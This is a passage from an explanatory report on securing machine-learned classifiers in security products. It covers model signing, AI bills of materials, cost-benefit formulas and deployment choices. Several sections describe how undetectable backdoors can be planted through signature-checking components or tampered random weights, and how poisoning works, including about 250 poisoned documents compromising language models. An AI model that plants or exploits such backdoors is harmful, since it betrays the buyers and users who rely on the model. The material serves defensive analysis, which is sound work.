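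Adoption of model signing has been uneven. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found publishers had used Hugging Face's older signing feature for fewer than 2% of its models. The newer tools reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF describes an experiment at Kaggle, Google's model hub.

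These signatures protect only the customers who check them. NVIDIA's NIM software automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes verifying the signature as a separate procedure that customers carry out with other tools.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. It extends the software bill of materials, which many companies already use to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2023 that such lists should include AI models and their data (Institute for Security and Technology, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026).

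In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on a minimum set of entries. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) lists some of them. A supplier would give each component's identity, hash, license and dependencies, as in an ordinary software list, plus the model's lineage, the origin and sensitivity of its datasets, and the protections against manipulated inputs. For a security classifier, the lineage could show whether the vendor started from a public model, and the dataset entries could show whether strangers supplied the training files.

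The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) describes these elements as "not mandatory", although some countries may require certain ones under other laws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the group also considers a list insufficient by itself and wants organizations to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. That would work well for a runtime such as TensorFlow, whose flaws have CVE numbers, but it would not have caught the flaw in Cylance's model, which had no CVE number.

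Public models currently provide little of this information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to create a bill of materials for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average score was 54 on the tool's 100-point completeness scale, and the highest was 69.

| Information | Share of models |
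|---|---|
| License | 73% |
| Training or related datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Even the average of 54 is too high, because some points are for entries the tool fills in itself, such as a serial number. But the tool also found no performance measurements or statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. Many Hugging Face pages contain such information, so the tool probably failed to extract it. The study is therefore better evidence of what a buyer can collect automatically than of what publishers have written. It also doesn't cover commercial security vendors, who would write their own lists.

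Even a complete list can be false because, as Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, nothing prevents a publisher from lying about a model. They propose a partial remedy for training data. Before release, the publisher calculates a short cryptographic commitment, which acts as a fingerprint of the entire dataset. The publisher can later prove whether a particular item was in the set without revealing any other item. In their tests, a commitment to 100 million items took 96 seconds to create, and each proof took a tiny fraction of a second. If researchers discovered a group of poisoned files, an antivirus vendor could use this method to show customers that it had not trained on them. However, the proof would cover only exact copies, so a slightly altered version of a poisoned file would count as a different item.

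The larger gap is that the publisher might have trained the model on some other dataset. Researchers have designed mathematical proofs that a model came from particular data, but none is yet practical for large models. Alternatives include letting a trusted auditor see the data and training on specialized hardware that records what it did. Erfan and colleagues also describe AIBoMGen, a tool that writes and signs the bill of materials during training, which makes the record harder to invent afterward.

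### Independent tests

To check a supplier's claims about performance, a buyer needs test files that the supplier didn't choose. Outside tests of Magika, for example, found weaknesses that its developers' own test had not shown. The version of Magika that Gmail uses in production is secret, so nobody outside Google can repeat such tests on it directly.

If a classifier catches all of 3,000 randomly chosen malicious files, the buyer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in a thousand files of that kind. But that estimate applies to future malware only if the malware resembles the sample. An attacker who knows of a weakness like Cylance's can disguise every file to exploit it, and the miss rate could then rise to 50% or more with no change in the model.

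The CERT Coordination Center advised developers to test their products with public toolkits that search for misleading inputs. These tests can expose a weakness before an attacker finds it, but they cover only the methods in the toolkit. A supplier that reports a good result should therefore also report which methods it tried and how much effort it allowed the simulated attacker.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that suppliers also sign their test results. The signature shows who vouched for the score and prevents anyone from altering it later, but it doesn't make the test harder or the sample more representative.

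### Backdoors that testing can't find

Cylance's weakness was accidental, but a dishonest trainer could build in one that only the trainer can use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a customer may have no practical way to find it.

In their definition, a backdoor consists of a training procedure that produces a classifier and a secret key, and a second procedure that uses the key to make a small change to any input that reverses the classifier's output. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from one that an honest trainer would have produced. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take impossibly long, such as trying every key.

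The researchers proved separate results for a black-box tester, who can only submit inputs and see the verdicts, and a white-box tester, who can also examine the weights and training data.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network with random internal weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns are hard to solve |
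| Can someone who sees the backdoor used copy it? | No | Yes, after a single example |
| Can it survive further training? | Yes | Unknown |

The black-box backdoor uses digital signatures. A hidden component in the altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature, and changes the verdict if it is. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the component. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography already depends on this assumption, so few people would dispute it.

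Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the component from someone who examines the model itself. An inspector might therefore notice a part of the network with no obvious purpose, but still couldn't produce an input that triggered it.

The white-box result is more alarming but much narrower. It applies to two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator, where training adjusts only the final layer. A dishonest trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers, which still look random to anyone without the key. For one kind of network, detecting the tampering would require solving lattice problems that also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. For the other, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

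The researchers call this result a "proof-of-concept". Training adjusts all the layers of most neural networks, presumably including ones like SnortML's, and nobody had shown that the white-box backdoor would survive this. The paper nevertheless concludes that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. That is accurate for someone who can only run tests, but the paper proves it for someone with the weights only in the two simple kinds of network.

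The proofs also don't suggest that ordinary classifiers contain backdoors. They assume that the trainer is dishonest or that someone has taken over the training, and they show what such a person could do without estimating how often it happens. They treat an input as a list of numbers that the attacker can adjust slightly. A malware author, however, has to produce a working program whose features have the right values, which may be much harder for some products than for others.

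A buyer therefore can't trust a supplier on the basis of a clean test alone. The file scanners that Hugging Face uses don't catch this kind of backdoor, because they look for hidden code and the backdoor consists only of weights.

### Poisoned training data

An honest supplier can also release a model with a backdoor if someone else has tampered with its training data. Security vendors are especially exposed to this because they need recent malware to train on, and much of it comes from public collections that anyone can contribute to.

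In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) tested backdoor poisoning on classifiers for Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps. They assumed that the attacker could contribute training files but could not choose their labels. The poisoned classifiers still worked on ordinary files but let through malware that carried a hidden pattern. None of the several defenses the researchers tried stopped the attacks completely. These were laboratory experiments on research models, some of them now old, so the success rates may not apply to current products.

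Training a language model on more clean text may not protect it from poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

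In a training set the size of Magika's, 250 files would be about one file in 96,000. The experiment doesn't show that so few would be enough, because a file classifier learns a different task from different data. The study's main backdoor was also fairly harmless, since it made the model produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. But the result undermines the argument that a dataset is safe because it is too large for an attacker to control much of it.

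There is little evidence of data poisoning from outside the laboratory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites joint reporting that attackers are already poisoning training data, and 2025 research that found several organizations had been victims. Its guidance doesn't describe the damage or identify the organizations, so it isn't clear whether any of them made security products.

### Retraining and simpler models

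These limits apply most strongly to a buyer who receives a large finished model and can only test it. A buyer or vendor with more access has better options.

One option is to train the model again from known data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes reproducible builds, in which the developer releases the components and instructions so that users can build the model and compare checksums. For neural networks, the checksums may differ even if everyone is honest, because graphics chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. In that case, the buyer can use the newly trained model instead of the supplier's weights.

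Retraining a model removes any backdoor that the supplier planted in the weights, but only if the buyer also generates the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can plant a backdoor by tampering with those numbers alone. Retraining does not remove poisoned examples from the training data. The cost may be modest for a classifier as small as Magika. Getting the data is harder, because suppliers often keep it private and, for an antivirus product, it consists largely of live malware.

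Further training on the supplier's weights takes less computation but is less reliable. The Australian guidance recommends fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) and pruning (deleting some of the weights) to reduce some hidden threats. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can alter a network so that its outputs stay the same but the usual method of further training doesn't change it at all. Fine-tuning may therefore disrupt a crude backdoor but leave a carefully built one intact.

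A vendor can also train several models on different parts of the data and investigate any files they disagree on. If poisoned files affected only one model, its verdicts would differ from those of the others. This method takes more computing power, and it fails if the poisoned files are spread through all the parts.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs, may help auditors inspect the weights themselves. Tools that measure each feature's influence could have revealed that text typical of one game had an unusually strong effect in Cylance's model, if someone had examined the right files. These tools are less likely to reveal a feature that matters only when a secret trigger is present.

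The surest way to make a model readable is to make it small. A decision tree sorts files using a series of tests, such as whether a program has a valid signature and whether it contains compressed code. If the tree has twenty tests, a reviewer can follow every path from the first test to the verdict. An exception for one game would appear as a branch, and the reviewer could ask why it was there. The reviewer would also find any hidden signature checker.

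Commercial malware classifiers that use trees often combine hundreds or thousands of them, and nobody can follow all their paths by hand. Severi and colleagues poisoned models of this kind as well as neural networks. A small tree usually catches less malware than a large model. One compromise is to use a readable model for the decisions that matter most, such as exempting a file from further scanning, and let the larger model only add warnings.

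### What governments tell buyers to ask

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, gives buyers a key question for each type of risk. Several of them correspond closely to the problems described here:

- Where does the supplier get its training data, and how does it check the quality?
- How does it make sure that nobody has tampered with the data or the model?
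- How does it verify that a saved model is free of malicious code?
- How does it design the model to withstand unusual inputs?
- How does it keep other software in the product from adding vulnerabilities?

The guidance also tells buyers to require bills of materials for the AI components and the ordinary software. Contracts should require suppliers to report security incidents and state who is responsible for what. A contract can also limit the supplier's use of the customer's data, give the customer a right to audit, and require the supplier to keep the service running.

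Some of this guidance is hard to apply to a security product. It recommends keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new one before use. Cisco distributes SnortML's models with its regular rule updates, and Cloudflare retrains its bot model continuously, so few customers could test every version in time. Customers could more realistically ask the supplier to announce new weights, keep the previous version available and publish its own test results.

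Following the advice to choose models with a bill of materials naming their data sources would also rule out most public models today, judging by the 39% in Erfan and colleagues' study. A large customer may be able to insist that a commercial vendor provide this document, but a small company buying a standard mail filter probably can't. The small company may learn more by asking whether the vendor has paid outsiders to attack the model, and whether it will show the results.

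In July 2026, CISA and its partners in other countries updated their general list of minimum entries (CISA, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, 2026). The G7 document supplements such lists, so a buyer should ask for both. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects the G7 elements to change as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A contract that refers to the current version of the elements will therefore stay useful longer than one that copies the 2026 list.

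## When the accuracy gain is worth the exposure

Audits and contracts can lower the risk of buying a learned classifier but can't eliminate it. A buyer has to decide whether catching more attacks is worth the remaining risk, and that depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical office network that records 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 would raise about three alarms a day, two of them real. If it wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000 instead, it would still classify 99.9% of harmless events correctly, but it would raise about 102 alarms a day, and about 98% of them would be false.

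The "base-rate fallacy" in Axelsson's title is the mistake of judging a test by its error rates while forgetting how rare the thing it looks for is. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, corrects the mistake:

Share of alarms that are real = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

When only a tiny share of events are malicious, even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than real ones. Raising the detection rate barely helps. If the more conservative of Axelsson's detectors caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, the share of its alarms that were real would fall only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limit on such a system is its ability to avoid false alarms rather than its ability to recognize attacks.

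Somebody also has to read the alarms, and Axelsson assumed this would be one security officer with other duties. Nobody had tested how many false alarms such a person would tolerate, so Axelsson turned to research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. An officer who ignores every alarm will miss even the attacks that the detector correctly flags.

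Axelsson's figures for the network were guesses. Attacks were also rare in a 1998 test that simulated traffic at a US Air Force base. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) reports 43 intrusion attempts in the test's 660,000 network sessions, or about 1 in 15,000. But the test's organizers chose how many attacks to include, so a buyer should count the attacks on its own systems instead of using either figure.

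### A formula for the yearly value

Missing an attack usually costs more than a false alarm, so a buyer also has to put a price on each kind of mistake. Ulvila and Gaffney compared detectors by expected cost, which multiplies the cost of each mistake by how often it happens. Their main analysis left out the cost of running a detector and the damage it does if it fails. With those added, the same approach gives the yearly value of adding a model to a scanner that already uses rules:

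Yearly value = N × [p × Δd × V − (1 − p) × Δf × C] − M − q × L

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Inputs scanned per year | 3.65 billion files (10 million a day) |
| p | Share of inputs that are malicious | 1 in 10,000 |
| Δd | Added detection rate | 2 percentage points |
| V | Loss avoided per extra catch | $200 |
| Δf | Added false-positive rate | 0.001 percentage points |
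| C | Cost of one false alarm | $5 |
| M | Yearly upkeep | $300,000 |
| q | Added yearly chance of a serious failure | Unknown |
| L | Cost of a serious failure | $20 million |

The first product in the brackets is the average gain per file from extra catches, and the second is the average loss from extra false alarms. The formula then subtracts upkeep and the expected cost of serious failures from the yearly total.

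Δd and Δf compare the scanner with the model to the same scanner without it. A model that detects 99% of malware adds no detections if the rules already catch the same files. In Cisco's test, SnortML detected 99.8% of attacks, but all the attacks had signatures, so the test gives no estimate of Δd. Δd and Δf also have to come from the same test at the same threshold. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a detector with fewer false alarms may be missing more attacks.

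### Working through the example

In the invented example, the scanner receives 1,000 malicious files a day. The model catches 20 that the rules would have missed, which saves $4,000. It also wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,999,000 harmless files, which costs $500. The net gain of $3,500 a day comes to about $1,278,000 a year, or $978,000 after upkeep.

Dividing $978,000 by the $20 million cost of a serious failure gives a break-even q of about 4.9%. If the model adds more than that to the annual chance of such a failure, or roughly one extra failure every 20 years, the company is better off without it.

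Changing one number at a time shows which assumptions matter most:

| Change to the example | Yearly value before serious failures | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|
| None | $978,000 | 4.9% |
| Model adds 0.5 points of detection | −$117,000 | None |
| 1 file in 100,000 is malicious | −$336,000 | None |
| 1 million files a day | −$172,000 | None |
| Added false positives of 1 in 40,480 | $709,000 | 3.5% |
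| Added false positives of 1 in 272 | −$65.9 million | None |

Where the table has no break-even q, the model loses money even if it never fails. With the other numbers unchanged, it must raise detection by at least 0.66 points to cover the cost of its false alarms and upkeep.

The false-positive rates in the last two rows are the lowest and highest that Cisco measured for SnortML on ordinary web requests. Files differ from web requests, so these rates can't be used to predict a file scanner's rate. But they show that false-positive rates for a single product can vary enough to determine whether the model is useful or ruinous. In practice, a company losing money at a rate of $66 million a year would turn the model off within days.

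The rare-malware row shows a loss because the model's ratio of Δd to Δf is too low. Before upkeep, a model pays for itself only if Δd/Δf exceeds (1 − p)C / (pV). In the original example this threshold is 250, and the model's ratio is 2,000. If malware is ten times rarer, the threshold rises to 2,500, and the same model falls short.

Upkeep costs about the same however many files the scanner checks. With these numbers, a company needs to scan about 2.3 million files a day to cover that cost. A smaller company can buy the model from a vendor that spreads the cost over many customers, but then one bad update can affect all of them at once.

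### Accuracy in tests and in use

Most buyers would take Δd and Δf from published tests, which tend to make models look better than they are. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common mistakes in each. In 90% of the papers, at least some of the data did not represent the real problem well. In 73%, the model learned at least partly from information it wouldn't have in use, for example because the researchers trained it on files newer than those in the test. Only 36% of the authors invited to a follow-up survey replied, but all of them accepted that their paper might contain at least one of the mistakes.

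The review counts mistakes but doesn't measure how much each one raised a paper's results, so Arp and colleagues repeated several experiments to find out. One tested Kitsune, a detector that uses a group of neural networks to examine 115 features of each network packet. On a recording of an attack by the Mirai malware, Kitsune detected 88% of malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A simple rule that counted packets in each ten-second window detected 99.6%. The attack was so conspicuous that almost any method would have found it. The researchers don't claim that their rule would work on a real network or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks. But the test gave no reason to prefer the neural networks, and the researchers note that unnecessary complexity also increases the attack surface and the cost of deployment.

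One attack can produce thousands of nearly identical network records. If researchers shuffle the records before dividing them into training and test sets, some from the same attack end up in each, and the model only has to recognize an attack it has already seen. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) repeated earlier work on CIC-IDS2017, a popular collection of network records, and got an F1 score of 0.997 with shuffled data. When Campos kept each attack campaign entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, the best score was 0.596, and that model missed more than half of the malicious records.

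Shuffling explains only part of the drop. Other researchers had corrected many wrong labels and badly divided records in the same collection, and the stricter test gave a score of 0.949 on their version, so errors in the data caused some of the models' apparent weakness. The stricter test was also deliberately hard, since some of the held-back attacks used tools that the model had not seen in training.

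Even the 0.949 result might not hold on another network. Campos trained models on the 2017 collection and tested them on one recorded in 2018 with many of the same attack tools. The best model detected 68% of malicious records, and another detected only 24%. When the models were trained on the 2018 collection and tested on the 2017 one, the best F1 score for telling attacks from ordinary traffic was 0.459. Arp and colleagues, citing Sommer and Paxson (2010), warn that real traffic is so varied that a threshold chosen in a test may give different results in use.

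### The files that reach the model

A scanner normally runs signature checks and other simple tests first, so the model judges only the files they leave unresolved. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects models that watch what a program does when it runs. Earlier researchers had tested such models in sandboxes, which are isolated computers for running suspicious programs, and reported that the models detected about 95% of malware with a 1% false-positive rate. Adjusting the test to include only the kinds of files that get past the first checks reduced detection to about 60%.

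The results were worse on customers' computers, where programs behave less predictably. Kaya and colleagues used about a million recordings from an antivirus company, covering 26,000 programs. Models trained in sandboxes detected about 17% of the malware, and those trained on recordings from customers' computers detected about 49%. Improved training methods raised these figures to 22% and 52%. The researchers tested published research models, so a commercial product might do better.

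A detection rate of 49% is better than it sounds, because all the malware in those recordings had already got past the company's other defenses. In the invented example, if the rules missed 40 of the 1,000 malicious files each day, a model that caught half of those 40 would add the full 2 percentage points of detection.

The false-positive rate is the harder requirement. At 1%, a model that checked all 10 million files would raise 100,000 false alarms a day. To keep false alarms near 100 a day, earlier checks would have to clear all but about 10,000 of the harmless files. A buyer therefore needs to know both how many files reach the model and how accurate it is on them.

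*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier based on decision trees on malware that was even harder to find. The classifier was trained on 2.6 million files and first tested on files from the following 12 weeks, where it detected 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. A separate evasive set contained 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal had detected at first. The classifier's average precision across all detection rates (1 is perfect) was 0.997 on the ordinary test and 0.57 when the evasive files replaced the ordinary malware.

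The two scores are not directly comparable, because malware made up half of the ordinary test and only about 2% of the harder one, and rarer malware alone lowers precision. A third test helps separate the effect of rarity from that of evasion. It mixed the same harmless files with malware from 75 families that were absent from the training data. Malware was rarer still, at just under 1%, yet the classifier scored 0.90. So the evasive files were difficult for reasons other than their rarity, while new families were only moderately difficult. This is encouraging for a vendor whose rules miss mostly new families, but published accuracy is little help in estimating Δd for a vendor whose rules miss mostly files built to evade detection.

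### Attackers change their methods

Even a good estimate of Δd goes out of date. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection with language models, describes how malware developers submit early versions to public scanning services and change the code until nothing detects it. Researchers call the resulting gap between training data and new files concept drift.

According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), vendors can respond either by retraining on a fixed schedule or by monitoring the model and retraining when they find drift. *Trident* reports that retraining works but is slow and expensive, because experts have to label the new files. Campos adds that retraining helps little if the new data is as narrow as the old.

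Drift therefore raises M and lowers Δd. In the invented example, the model stops paying for itself once its advantage falls from 2 points to 0.66, even if upkeep stays at $300,000. The 12-week test by Joyce and colleagues suggests that decline may take longer than a few months, but the test measured ordinary changes in malware, not attackers' attempts to evade that particular classifier.

### An unknown chance of failure

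No public data give q for security products. Incidents such as the Cloudflare outage show that serious failures happen, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate a rate: how many products contain learned models, how long they have run and how often they have failed. Some failures also go unnoticed, as when a model lets malware through.

A company's own experience doesn't help much either. After ten years without a serious failure, it could be 95% confident only that q is below about 26%. It would need about 60 years without one to be equally confident that q is below the 4.9% in the example. Studying 60 customers of the same product for one year would not be equivalent, because they share its weights, runtime and updates and could all fail together.

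Other inputs are easier to estimate but still uncertain. Ulvila and Gaffney advise companies to list the steps staff take after an alarm and estimate the cost of each, including any slowdown for users. The cost of a missed attack is harder to estimate because companies rarely share such figures. Ulvila and Gaffney recommend using a company's own records where possible and treating industry surveys as a rough guide.

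L also depends on whose losses it includes. A vendor may owe its customers only a refund after an outage that costs them far more. If the vendor puts only its own costs into the formula, a model can look profitable to the vendor even though its customers together lose money.

### Embedding against restraint

The main reason to put a model in a security product is that rules can't keep up with new attacks or the volume of files. A model can sometimes recognize a new malware family on the day it appears, and no group of analysts could read millions of files a day. In Gmail, Magika's better file-type identification let Google send 11% more files to specialized scanners.

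A model that is no better than the rules can also be useful if it makes different mistakes. Ulvila and Gaffney considered a company that adds a weaker detector to a stronger one, where a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. They calculated that the pair would cost a little over half as much per session as the stronger detector alone, even though the weaker one was inferior at every setting. But they assumed that the detectors make mistakes independently. Joyce and colleagues labeled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products detected it, so a model trained on those labels will tend to share the products' blind spots. They reduced this problem by waiting at least 30 days so the products could catch up.

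Handwritten detection rules can also fail. They caused the CrowdStrike outage, which was larger than Cloudflare's. The formula accounts for this because q is only the chance of failure that the model adds. If a model let a vendor send out fewer emergency rule updates, q could be negative.

A company has the most reason for restraint when it could not survive the worst case. The formula treats a 4.9% chance of losing $20 million as equal to a certain loss of $978,000, but a small company might recover from the smaller loss and go bankrupt from the larger. In the example, one serious failure would cancel more than 20 years of gains. Managers are also likely to give the risk too little weight, because they see the gains in every monthly report but don't see the risk until the failure happens.

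Models can also make false alarms more expensive, because correcting a model's mistake takes longer than fixing a bad rule. If a model keeps flagging a company's own invoicing program, the company may have to exempt the program from scanning or wait for the vendor to retrain the model, and C grows with each day of waiting. Models also need permanent upkeep. If the vendor stops updating the runtime or retraining the weights, the detector gets less accurate and its known flaws accumulate.

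Because q is so uncertain, the decision should usually depend on the size of Δd. If a model adds less than the 0.66 points that the example requires, it isn't worth having, so there is no need to estimate q. If it adds several points on the company's own traffic, there is still a gain even with a fairly pessimistic q. For results in between, a company can change how it uses the model.

### Other ways to use the same model

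| Use of the model | Terms that improve | Terms that get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Help analysts write rules | q and usually Δf | Δd |
| Score files in an isolated process | L and often q | M |
| Raise alerts without blocking | L and sometimes C | V |
| Score files silently during a trial | None, but the trial measures Δd and Δf | V, which is zero until the trial ends |

A vendor can keep the model in its laboratory, where it picks out suspicious files and analysts write rules for the ones that turn out to be malicious. Customers then receive no weights or runtime, and a person checks each finding before it can block anything. However, attacks get through while analysts write the rules, and some attacks vary too much for any rule to cover. The vendor must still protect its laboratory from malicious model files.

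If this arrangement kept half of the added detection in the example, with no added false alarms and the same upkeep, it would be worth $430,000 a year and add almost no chance of a serious failure at customers. Embedding the model is worth $978,000 minus the expected cost of failures, so it is the better choice only if q is below about 2.7%. A vendor that does not know whether q is 1% or 5% has a good reason to start in the laboratory.

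Running the model in an isolated process, as SnortML's design would allow, mainly lowers L by containing break-ins and crashes. If isolation cut L from $20 million to $5 million and added $50,000 to yearly upkeep, the break-even q would rise from 4.9% to about 18.5%. Few other changes add as much safety for the money. However, isolation doesn't limit the harm from wrong verdicts. If new weights cause the model to flag every spreadsheet as malware and the scanner acts on those verdicts, customers lose their files even though the model's process is working normally.

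Limiting the model to raising alerts prevents that failure, since nothing is removed until a person agrees. Alerting also lowers V, because an attack can do damage before anyone reads the alert. If V fell by half to $100, the yearly value before serious failures would drop from $978,000 to $248,000, and alerting would have to cut L by about three-quarters to keep the same break-even q. C may rise or fall, depending on whether an analyst's time costs more than a wrongly blocked file.

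Many detectors are accurate enough only to alert people, not to block activity automatically. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) examined research systems that trace attacks through the connections between a computer's programs and files. On one test recording, they flagged between 62,125 and 95,000 items, too many for staff to check. So many were harmless that blocking any single flagged item would almost always have been a mistake. The study's own tool narrows each alert to 30 connections, and the study reports that 98% of the resulting blocks would have been correct. A buyer should look for similar results on more than one recording, but the study is right that a system that alerts people must send few enough alerts for them to read.

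A silent trial costs the least and provides the numbers needed for the other choices. The model scores real traffic, as new versions of Cloudflare's bot model do, but its verdicts have no effect. Staff check only the files that the model flags and the rules pass, about 120 a day in the example, so two weeks of checking would cost about $8,400 at $5 a file. They should find about 280 malicious files if the model adds 2 points of detection, but only about 70 if it adds 0.5 points, in which case they can drop the model before it has blocked anything.

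The trial can't measure q, and the runtime is exposed to hostile files unless the company runs it on a separate machine, using copies of the traffic. Attackers also have no reason to adapt until the model goes live and starts blocking them, so the staff should keep checking a sample of its verdicts and recalculate Δd after the first few months of live use.
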